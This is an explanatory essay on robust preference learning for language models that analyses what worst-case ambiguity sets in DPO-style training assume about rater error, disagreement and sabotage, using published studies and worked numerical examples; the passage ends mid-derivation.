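# What worst-case ambiguity sets implicitly assume about the people giving feedback

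## What is an ambiguity set, and how does it enter preference learning?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to human judgments about its answers. People called raters read a prompt and two candidate answers and choose the better one, and developers then train the model on a large collection of these choices. The choices are an imperfect guide because raters get tired, misread and disagree with one another, and they may come from a narrower population than the model's future users.

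One family of remedies trains against the worst case. The developer specifies a collection of alternatives to the recorded choices, called an ambiguity set, and picks the model that does best when the least favourable alternative is true. The alternatives may be other distributions of the data, other reward functions, or other mixtures of groups. Including some alternatives and leaving out others amounts to a claim about how raters go wrong, but the set's mathematical form looks neutral, and developers seldom state the claim.

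### From a comparison to a loss

Developers usually draw both answers from a recent version of the model in training and show them side by side. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces that ask for more than a choice between the two, such as a rating on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties. But developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so a record consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept slightly more detail when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

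Language models now supply many labels too, because they cost far less than people. Leading developers have not made public how they divide labeling between people and models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that the reverse is true of synthetic labels.

To turn labels into a training target, developers need an assumption about how a rater chooses. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

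P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this formula corresponds to one kind of error, in which random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed relative of the bell curve) affects each comparison. On this view, raters are interchangeable, and any disagreement between them is noise around a single truth.

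A reward model is a network that outputs the score r. For a record with prompt x, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, its training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected answer scores higher. In the classic method, the developer then trains the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for differing from a fixed reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

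Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known solution to the penalised problem. If π₀ is the reference model, the best model for a reward r gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The term with Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

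−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO uses no separate reward model, but its derivation still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Anyone who trains with DPO has already made an assumption about raters before adding any robustness.

### Minimising the worst expected loss

Ordinary training averages one of these losses over the records. The average is the right objective if the records have the same distribution as the preferences that matter after release. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops that condition. With θ for the model's parameters, z for a record, ℓ for the loss and U for the ambiguity set, its objective is

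min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q ℓ(θ; z) ],

where E_Q is the expected loss when records follow the distribution Q. It helps to picture a game in which the developer moves first and an adversary answers with the most damaging distribution in U. The adversary is a device of the mathematics and should not be confused with a hostile rater, who is a person and may or may not exist.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with certain averages, including implausible ones that ample data would rule out. Later sets contained the distributions near a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. Kuhn and colleagues also connect the approach with ambiguity aversion,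 people's tendency to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion may justify caution in general, but it doesn't determine which distributions a developer should be cautious about.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put the DPO loss into this objective. Their worry was that preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time, while the training data stay fixed. They defined the set as all distributions Q with

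D(Q, P₀) ≤ ρ,

which displays three of the choices that a developer has to make. P₀ is the centre, D is the distance, and ρ is the radius.

The fourth choice is which component of the data may move. Xu and colleagues write the probability of a complete record as a product:

P(record) = P(prompt) × P(answer pair | prompt) × P(label | prompt, answer pair).

The first factor depends on who sends prompts and what they ask about, and the second depends on the model that wrote the answers. Only the third describes how raters respond to a given comparison. An ambiguity set around the whole product lets all three vary at once, within one shared radius.

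In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) think that letting prompts, answers and labels all vary gives the adversary too much freedom, because it can put weight on prompts and answers that hardly ever occur. They argue that developers control the pool of prompts and the model that produces the answers, and that uncertainty about both shrinks as data accumulate. Uncertainty about labels remains, because more data does not remove subjectivity and inconsistency. They therefore fix the distributions of prompts and answers and let only the label probabilities vary. This argument is reasonable when users' questions resemble those in the prompt pool, but weaker when a new population brings new questions as well as new preferences.

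When records carry a group tag, the ambiguity set can be divided more finely. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a separate centre, distance and radius for the mixture of groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels on each answer pair. It does not vary the answer pairs themselves, because the dataset fixes them in advance. If the radii for prompts and labels are zero, only the group mixture can vary.

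The other three parts also carry assumptions. Centring the set on the recorded data assumes that the records are roughly right, so that the truth is close to them. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, names systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO. This is a limitation because, if most of the error is already in the centre, a small neighbourhood around it may not include the truth. The distance determines what counts as close. Dong contrasts Kullback–Leibler sets, which reweight the existing records, with Wasserstein sets, which move probability to similar records with a penalty for moving it, and concludes that a set's geometry determines which shifts it covers, whatever its size. The radius sets how far raters may depart from the centre. At a radius of zero, the set contains only the centre, and DRO becomes ordinary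 training.

### One pair of answers and three kinds of raters

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Suppose that 80% of raters belong to a group M, whose members prefer A with probability 0.9, and 20% belong to a group N, whose members prefer A with probability 0.2. A label from a randomly drawn rater then favours A with probability

q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

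This is the pooled preference rate, the share of all raters, taken together, who prefer A.

The same labels, 76% of them for A, could also come from other populations. Every rater may prefer A but press the wrong button 24% of the time, so that the flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of what the rater prefers, is 0.24. Or the honest raters may all prefer A and never slip, while 24% of the labels come from people who mark B every time to damage the model.

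More labels of the same kind would make the 0.76 figure more precise but would not settle which explanation is true. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general reason, using the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or income. The learner observes only an average over the hidden context, and diverse raters and erratic raters can produce the same average. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If 80% of customers are well off, a developer who treated the other 20% as noise would discard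 the preferences of the students who most needed the information.

Rater identifiers would partly help. With several labels from each person, uniform misclicking would look different from a minority that mostly chooses B. But a minority of dissenters could still look much like a minority of saboteurs, and telling them apart requires a judgment about motives, which the labels do not contain.

Ordinary training does not choose among the three populations. Let s be the probability that a model assigns to "A preferred to B". Its expected loss on this pair is

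−0.76 log s − 0.24 log(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = 0.76. A flexible model, one free to give each answer any reward, therefore learns 0.76, with a reward gap of log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15. Group M alone would have produced a gap of 2.20 and group N alone a gap of −1.39, so the learned value describes neither. With many answers instead of two the result is less direct: Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks each answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

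The learned preference probability is a convenient way to compare methods on this pair, and the baseline is 0.76. Two ordinary decisions change it through assumptions about raters, even without an ambiguity set. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote among raters before training and treat the minority labels as noise. With three independent votes per pair, the share of labels for A rises from 0.76 to 0.85; with very many votes it approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed in their loss that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward. A model with reward-based probability s then predicts a label for A with probability 0.9s + 0.05, and matching that to 0.76 gives s = 0.79.

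This section compares methods by s, the learned probability that A is preferred to B, rather than by how often the finished model writes A. Under DPO, the odds of A against B, relative to the reference model, change by a factor of (s/(1 − s))^(1/β). For s = 0.76, that factor is about 3 when β is 1 and about 100,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest lead in the labels into near-certainty in the output, so it matters greatly whether a robust method pushes s below one half.

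One can find what an ambiguity set assumes about raters by asking what they would have to be like for its worst case to be real. Suppose a developer centres a set at a 0.76 probability that the label favours A, lets only that probability vary, and measures distance as the difference between two probabilities. With a radius of 0.10, the set runs from 0.66 to 0.86. For any model that leans towards A, the loss is greatest when support for A is lowest, so the worst case is 0.66, and a flexible model trained against it learns 0.66.

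For two groups with fixed preferences, 0.66 would be the true rate if group N made up 34% of the population instead of 20%. That could easily happen if recruitment had missed part of the group, so the caution is reasonable in that case. For unanimous raters who misclick, 0.66 describes people who slip 34% of the time. But the damage in that population comes from slips already in the data. Without them the rate would be 1, which lies outside the set, in the opposite direction from the worst case. A larger radius does not help, because at 0.24 the set runs from 0.52 to 1 and includes the true rate, but a model trained against the worst case learns 0.52. The numbers are the same when unanimous honest raters are mixed with hostile labels. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics, the field that deals with outliers and corrupted data, arise from optimising for the best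 distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst.

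## How do real raters err and disagree?

When raters disagree about a single pair, their labels alone cannot show whether the cause is different tastes, mistakes or sabotage. Studies that collect several labels for the same pair, or ask the same person twice, give some idea of which explanation fits real raters.

### How often raters agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had clear preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs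 and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Raw percentages can make agreement look stronger than it is, because raters sometimes agree by chance. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time.

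Data on how often raters agree with themselves are scarcer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on personal memories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were judging for themselves, so uncertainty about what another user would want can't explain the changes.

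The Bradley–Terry model predicts that choices are least stable when two answers are close in quality, and the repeated judgments are consistent with this. Participants repeated 17 of 29 slight preferences (59%) and 34 of 46 strong ones (74%), though with so few judgments the gap could easily be chance. Perhaps more surprisingly, they did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

These figures imply a rough flip rate. If a rater has a fixed preference and each label independently reverses it with probability ε, two labels match with probability

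(1 − ε)² + ε².

A match rate of 68% gives a flip rate of ε = 0.20, with 0.29 for slight preferences and 0.15 for strong ones. The true rates are probably lower, because the study also counted a change to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. Even so, the estimates suggest that some noise-corrected losses simplify by assuming the same flip rate for all pairs.

### Bad raters or hard questions?

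Some defences against bad labels try to identify the people who produce them, which works best if unreliable raters are a distinct class. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a class in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, researchers measured how much the rater's scores varied within the theme, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the rater scored prompts on one theme no more consistently than prompts picked at random. Most raters averaged below 1, and the averages varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences. In a model covering 97 raters, the variance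 between themes was 4.5 times the variance between raters.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of error. A careful rater should score a mild request and a severe one on the same theme differently, and that raises the ratio. Two or three saboteurs could also go unnoticed in a distribution of about a hundred people. But the result counts against the idea that an ordinary pool divides into good and bad raters, and it suggests that reliability depends at least as much on the question as on the person.

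How consistently a rater scores also seems to depend on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, which nearly everyone considered harmless, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

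Their figures for PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, are harder to interpret. In the main analysis, they count 136 of 683 similar pairs as inconsistent (20%), but in a robustness check on a much larger pool the rate is 55%. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the rater may have given different scores because the replies were different. But one rater scored the same response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such cases prove that instability exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

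The less consistent raters in PluriHarms, those with below-median ratios, also scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation they describe, which draws five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Consistent raters are not necessarily right about harm, but if mistakes lean one way, collecting more labels does not cancel them out.

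Raters who let a language model answer for them cause a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to write summaries. That figure is old and concerns writing, so it is a poor guide to how many raters use language models to compare answers. That number is also hard to measure, because detectors of machine-written text need text to analyze, and raters who only click A or B don't write any.

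Copied answers are correlated, which makes them more damaging than the same number of random slips. Suppose that honest raters choose A 76% of the time, but 20% of the pool copies its answers from the same model. The recorded share for A is then 81% if the model picks A and 61% if it picks B, however many raters the developer hires. The raters who copy would also agree with one another, so a simple agreement check could rank them among the best.

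Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose scoring raters by how well their answers match their peers' after accounting for what a language model would have answered. They added simulated cheaters to real datasets, and their method was the most robust of those they compared at detecting raters who guessed or copied on some questions. They warn that a rater who first forms an opinion and then decides whether to cheat may be impossible to catch without many verified answers.

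### Taste and values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of answer pairs on which raters disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or considered minor, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that it is wrong to treat it as noise.

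That conclusion may be too strong. A difference in length explains how two reasonable people could disagree, but it doesn't show that either would make the same choice next week. If people repeat only about two thirds of their choices, much of the disagreement could come from weak preferences that change with mood or attention. Stable disagreement should produce a pattern across many of the same person's choices.

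In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one rater favoured texts from reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most criteria, while another chose them in only 37% of overall judgments. The paper attributes the difference to coherent personal strategies, but calls the pattern only suggestive.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of values. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from security to self-expression. People differed widely within every country, but their scores had a single peak near the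 balanced position. Some of the spread must be noise, because each score rests on only about seven choices. The survey therefore supports the idea that values differ, but gives less support to a model with a few sharply defined groups.

Ordinary preference data may hide these differences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, in 60–80% of cases, a language model asked for four answers produced none that expressed traditional or security-focused values. A rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one. This may partly explain why length and formatting are so prominent in the disagreements researchers have catalogued, since answers that express the same values still differ in style.

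Values are not completely fixed either. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their backgrounds affected their judgments of fairness, which led some to change their views. The study was qualitative and does not estimate how often this happens, but it suggests that the design of a task can influence the opinions the task records.

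People with unusual opinions are also harder to model, even for methods that try to represent everyone. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' judgments instead of a consensus. They used 46 English datasets of text ratings on subjects such as hate speech and politeness. Mean squared error rose by 0.025, or about 250 squared points on a 100-point scale, for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others. The number of labels a rater had contributed made no clear difference to the error.

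Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions. However, they measure a rater's disagreement as the share of other raters who gave a different rating, which is high both for a thoughtful dissenter and for someone who clicks at random. No algorithm can predict random clicks, even with more examples. The result could therefore reflect neglected opinions, noisy raters or both.

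### What the datasets record

Separating these explanations requires information about who gave each label, and common datasets vary in how much of it they include. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) compares the rater pools of three of these datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Information about raters | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | About 115 | None attached to individual labels | One, with no rater listed |
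| PRISM | Over 1,500 | Demographics and value profiles | Usually one, since people score replies in their own conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | Demographics, with samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in five countries | At least ten for over 2,582 sets of answers |

Anthropic HH, a widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, came from workers on Mechanical Turk. Imai and colleagues treat it as relatively homogeneous, but only with respect to observable differences, and few differences can be observed without rater identifiers.

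Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey, is much more informative. It has 233,319 comparisons, or about 73 per rater, which is enough to look for individual raters' habits. Ten or more people rated some of the sets of answers, so we can estimate the pooled preference rate for those sets directly.

Developers sometimes remove disagreement from a dataset before releasing it. The original public version of HelpSteer2, for example, left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. A robust method trained on such a release centres its ambiguity set on data that makes raters look more unanimous than they were.

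### Why one label cannot separate a slip from a dissent

If everyone has the same flip rate ε, and q is the share of raters who really prefer answer A, the share of recorded labels that favour A is

p = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε.

This equation has two unknowns, q and ε. Suppose p is 0.76. If nobody slips, q is also 0.76. If ε is 0.10, q is about 0.83, and if ε is 0.20, as the repeated judgments above suggest, q is about 0.93.

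With one label per pair, the developer doesn't observe p, so the reward model has to infer it from similar pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models do this badly. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters diverged as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label.

Labels from more people would reveal only p, but asking the same people again adds information about slips. The table shows what would happen if we asked each of the three populations from the earlier example again, assuming any randomness in their answers is independent each time.

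| Population | Two different raters agree | One rater repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% choose A with probability 0.9, and 20% with probability 0.2 | 64% | 79% |
| Everyone prefers A but slips 24% of the time | 64% | 64% |
| 76% always choose A, and 24% are saboteurs who always choose B | 64% | 100% |

Repeating a question still doesn't distinguish saboteurs from sincere dissenters, and it also misses people who consistently misunderstand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. If each rater applies their own reading consistently, repeating the question won't reveal the difference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies sources of disagreement, including unclear tasks and ambiguous language, and notes that ambiguity can affect groups in systematically different ways.

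Repeating some items is a cheap, basic check for slips. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings so that people don't just remember their first answer.

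## What do sets around the whole dataset assume about raters?

Few preference datasets show a rater the same item twice, and many do not record who gave each label. The simplest robust methods need neither repeated items nor rater identities. They treat each record as one object and place an ambiguity set around the distribution of records. Developers usually measure distance from the data by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation or Wasserstein distance. KL and total variation sets, as developers apply them, only reweight existing records. Wasserstein sets also let the records change, which allows for a different kind of rater mistake.

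### Reweighting the records that exist

KLDPO, one of two methods that Xu and colleagues developed, combines DPO with a KL set. Suppose a dataset has n records, each with weight 1/n, and the current model has loss ℓᵢ on record i. The adversary chooses new weights wᵢ to

maximise Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) ≤ ρ and Σ wᵢ = 1.

The first constraint keeps the new weights within KL radius ρ of the old ones. With a multiplier τ for that constraint and μ for the second, the best choice of wᵢ satisfies

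ℓᵢ − τ[log(n wᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0, so wᵢ = (1/n) · exp[(ℓᵢ − μ − τ)/τ].

Only ℓᵢ differs between records, so the weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). μ makes the weights add up to one, and τ makes the divergence equal ρ. A larger radius ρ means a smaller τ, which shifts more weight to high-loss records. Xu and colleagues simplify this by fixing τ, which they call a temperature, and leaving ρ implicit. At each step, KLDPO computes weights from the losses in the current batch and trains on the reweighted records.

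The starting weight multiplies everything else in the formula, so a record that nobody provided has weight zero at every temperature. A developer who relies on a KL set therefore assumes that the sample includes every relevant kind of rater and that only their proportions may be wrong. Suppose ten members of group M, who each choose A with probability 0.9, supply all the labels for a pair. There is a 35% chance that all ten favour A. If they do, no distribution in the set includes a label for B, however large the radius.

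Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the assumption stronger. If that label favours A, no distribution in the KL set includes a label favouring B on the same pair. The adversary can only put more weight on other pairs, where raters chose answers to which the model assigns low probability. Whether those labels affect the first pair depends on how the model generalises.

### One pair at a fixed temperature

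In the earlier example, many raters label one pair and 76% of the labels favour A. It is easiest to see what KLDPO does at τ = 1, where the weight of a record is proportional to 1 divided by the probability that the model gave its label. If the model starts at s = 0.76, the reweighted labels split evenly, because 0.76/0.76 equals 0.24/0.24. That pulls the model towards 0.5. But at s = 0.5 both labels have the same loss, so the weights return to normal and pull the model back towards 0.76. Training settles where the model's prediction matches the reweighted share:

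s/(1 − s) = (0.76/0.24) · [(1 − s)/s]^(1/τ).

If L is the log-odds of s, taking logarithms gives L = log(0.76/0.24) − L/τ, and therefore

L = [τ/(1 + τ)] · log(0.76/0.24).

KLDPO shrinks the log-odds by the factor τ/(1 + τ). The table shows the result for several temperatures and the KL radius each one implies. The last column gives the share of group N in the population that would make the learned value the true preference rate.

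| Temperature τ | Learned probability s | Implied radius (nats) | Matching share of group N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary DPO) | 0.76 | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.036 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.129 | 53% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.158 | 57% |

At τ = 1, KLDPO makes the same prediction as ordinary training would if group N were almost twice as large. Lowering the temperature τ moves the prediction closer to a tie, but never past it.

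A developer might hope to protect group N by choosing a radius large enough to include its preferences. Only 20% of that group's labels favour A, so its distance from the pooled data is

0.2 log(0.2/0.76) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.24) ≈ 0.70 nats.

A set with that radius contains group N's label distribution, but it also contains an even split, which is 0.158 nats away, and the unanimous choice of A, at 0.274 nats. If the model adopted group N's view and predicted 0.2, the adversary could switch to unanimous support for A, making the expected loss 1.61. Predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the labels are, so 0.5 minimizes the worst-case loss at every radius from 0.158 upwards. A developer who includes a minority's preferences in the set therefore gets a model that is indifferent between the answers, which may be an improvement for the minority but doesn't match its preferences.

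All the pairs in a dataset also share one radius. If there are 1,000 equally common pairs, changing the labels on one of them to match group N uses only 0.0007 nats of the radius. Changing all of them would use 0.70 nats if each had the same rates as the example. A small radius for the dataset can therefore allow complete reversals on a few pairs, and the adversary chooses the pairs where a reversal raises the loss most.

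### When pairs share parameters

A model with separate parameters for every pair would shrink each prediction towards a tie independently. Real models share parameters, so reweighting can push a prediction past one half.

Consider a reward model with only two adjustable numbers, one for citing a source and one for length, trained on 9,200 records:

- In 8,000 records the answers differ only in whether they cite a source, and 95% of labels favour the one that does.
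- In 1,000 records they differ only in length, and 76% of labels favour the longer one.
- In 200 records one answer is long and cites a source, the other is short and does not, and every label favours the short one.

Ordinary training gives a probability of 0.57 that a rater prefers the longer of two answers that differ only in length. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives 0.47, so the model leans towards the shorter answer, although three quarters of the labels on that comparison favour the longer one. The last 200 records cause this reversal. Their losses are high because they contradict what the model learned about sources, so each gets about 3.3 times the weight of a record in which the rater chose the cited answer. The model reduces those losses mainly by lowering its reward for length, where the opposing evidence is weaker.

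A minority of labels can therefore change a model's preference on a pair, even if those labels are about other pairs. The 200 labels might come from people who need short, plain answers, a group the developer recruited too rarely, or from a batch in which the interface swapped the buttons. KLDPO gives the labels the same weight in both cases because the weight depends only on the loss. This makes the method sensitive to outliers.

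### Total variation and the choice of questions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With radius ρ, the adversary moves a share ρ of the total weight from the records with the lowest losses to the record with the highest loss. On the example pair, the distance is the difference between two probabilities, which is how we measured the move from 0.76 to 0.66 earlier. A radius of 0.26 produces a tie, and 0.56 is enough to include group N. In principle, the adversary can also put weight on records outside the data.

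Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used total variation sets in reward modelling, policy optimisation and DPO. Their algorithms calculate the worst weights within each small batch, so they too can only reweight existing records. The paper's main aim, unlike that of Xu and colleagues, was to keep models working when users' prompts differ from those in training. On that view raters can be entirely reliable, and the problem is that developers asked them about the wrong prompts.

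Their ambiguity set for reward modelling and DPO does not express this view precisely, because it covers complete records, prompts and labels together. If two raters disagree about the same pair, the adversary can weight their labels differently, which amounts to changing opinion without changing the prompts. If each pair has only one label, more weight on a record could mean that users will ask that question more often or that people like its rater are more common than the data suggest, and the calculation is the same either way. Jian and Yang separate the two interpretations by giving prompts and labels their own radii, and Kim and colleagues do so by letting only the labels vary.

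Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% at ρ = 0.2. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 points, that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat examples fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. At larger radii, the average dropped to 61.0% (ρ = 0.4) and 46.4% (ρ = 1), the latter below the 50% expected by chance. The collapse isn't surprising, because at ρ = 1 the adversary can put all the weight in a batch on its single worst record.

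DPO tolerated large radii better. On test data from the same source as the training data, accuracy rose steadily from 60.9% to 64.5% as ρ went from 0 to 1. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations from a different source, it rose from 61.1% to a peak of 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. Protection against new prompts should help little when the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so some of the benefit may come from training harder on difficult examples rather than from this protection.

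### The price of changing a label

Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between records. The developer has to specify the ground cost, which is the cost of changing one record into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ground cost as the place to encode knowledge about which cases are similar. They also note that KL divergence may be undefined when two distributions barely overlap, whereas a transport cost still measures how far apart they are. For preference data, a Wasserstein set can therefore include distributions that contain a rewritten answer no rater saw, or an existing pair with the opposite label.

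The distance assigned to flipping a label determines whether the set allows for rater error. Suppose that only labels can change and that each flip counts as a distance c. The simplest version of the overall distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves, so a radius of ρ allows a fraction ρ/c of the labels to flip. On the example pair, the share for A can fall from 0.76 to 0.76 − ρ/c. With a radius of 0.10, the share can fall to 0.66 if c is 1. If c is 0.2, it can fall to 0.26, and because that range includes an even split, a flexible model learns a tie. If flips are impossible, the model stays at 0.76, and the developer in effect assumes that every label is correct. A finite c also helps when all ten sampled raters chose A, where a KL set did not.

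Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, state their price explicitly. For two records z and z′, their ground cost is

d(z, z′) = ‖Δψ − Δψ′‖ + |Δr − Δr′| + |y − y′|.

Here Δψ is the difference between the features of the two answers, Δr is the difference between their rewards, and y is the label, coded as 0 or 1. The last term adds 1 to the distance between two records if their labels differ. This term is meant to cover labelling noise, and two records are meant to be close only if an expert would find their preference information nearly identical.

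The formula also allows another way to reverse a preference, which Sahu and Wells do not discuss and which can have a lower transport cost. The adversary can exchange the two answers and keep the label, at a cost of 2‖Δψ‖ + 2|Δr|. This is less than 1 whenever ‖Δψ‖ + |Δr| is below 0.5, so a reversal has a low cost when the answers are alike and a cost of at most 1 when they are very different. This is quite plausible as a description of raters, since people seem to change their minds more often about slight preferences than about strong ones. But the features and the reward model determine which answers count as alike. Dong warns that a transport cost may not reflect human similarity, and two answers that differ by one "not" could have very similar features and opposite meanings.

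The penalty for flipping a label also matters only if the loss depends on the label. REBEL, the algorithm that Sahu and Wells make robust, uses least squares to train a language model to match the difference between two answers' rewards. Those rewards come from a fixed reward model and the label does not appear in the loss, so an adversary would gain nothing by flipping it. Any mistakes by raters are already in the reward model, and the ambiguity set takes that model's scores as its starting point. The label does appear in the loss for the robust versions of DPO that Sahu and Wells also analyse, so the penalty matters there.

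### What WDPO perturbs in practice

Xu and colleagues' second method, WDPO, starts from a Wasserstein set over complete records, but finding the worst case in that set directly would be too expensive. They replace it with ordinary DPO plus a penalty:

average loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇ℓ‖²),

where ∇ℓ measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. The penalty is large if a small edit to a prompt or an answer would greatly alter the loss. Words are discrete and have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues take it at the output of the embedding layer, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The label is not part of that output and never moves. WDPO in practice therefore assumes that raters labelled every pair correctly and would have given the same labels if the texts had been slightly different. The second half of that assumption is doubtful, given how often raters in PluriHarms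 changed their scores when a request appeared in different words.

The penalty also acts differently from reweighting. On the example pair, the loss on a label for A changes at a rate of 1 − s per unit of reward gap, and the loss on a label for B at a rate of s. If the sensitivity of the reward gap to the input stays fixed, the penalty is therefore smallest where

0.76(1 − s)² + 0.24s²

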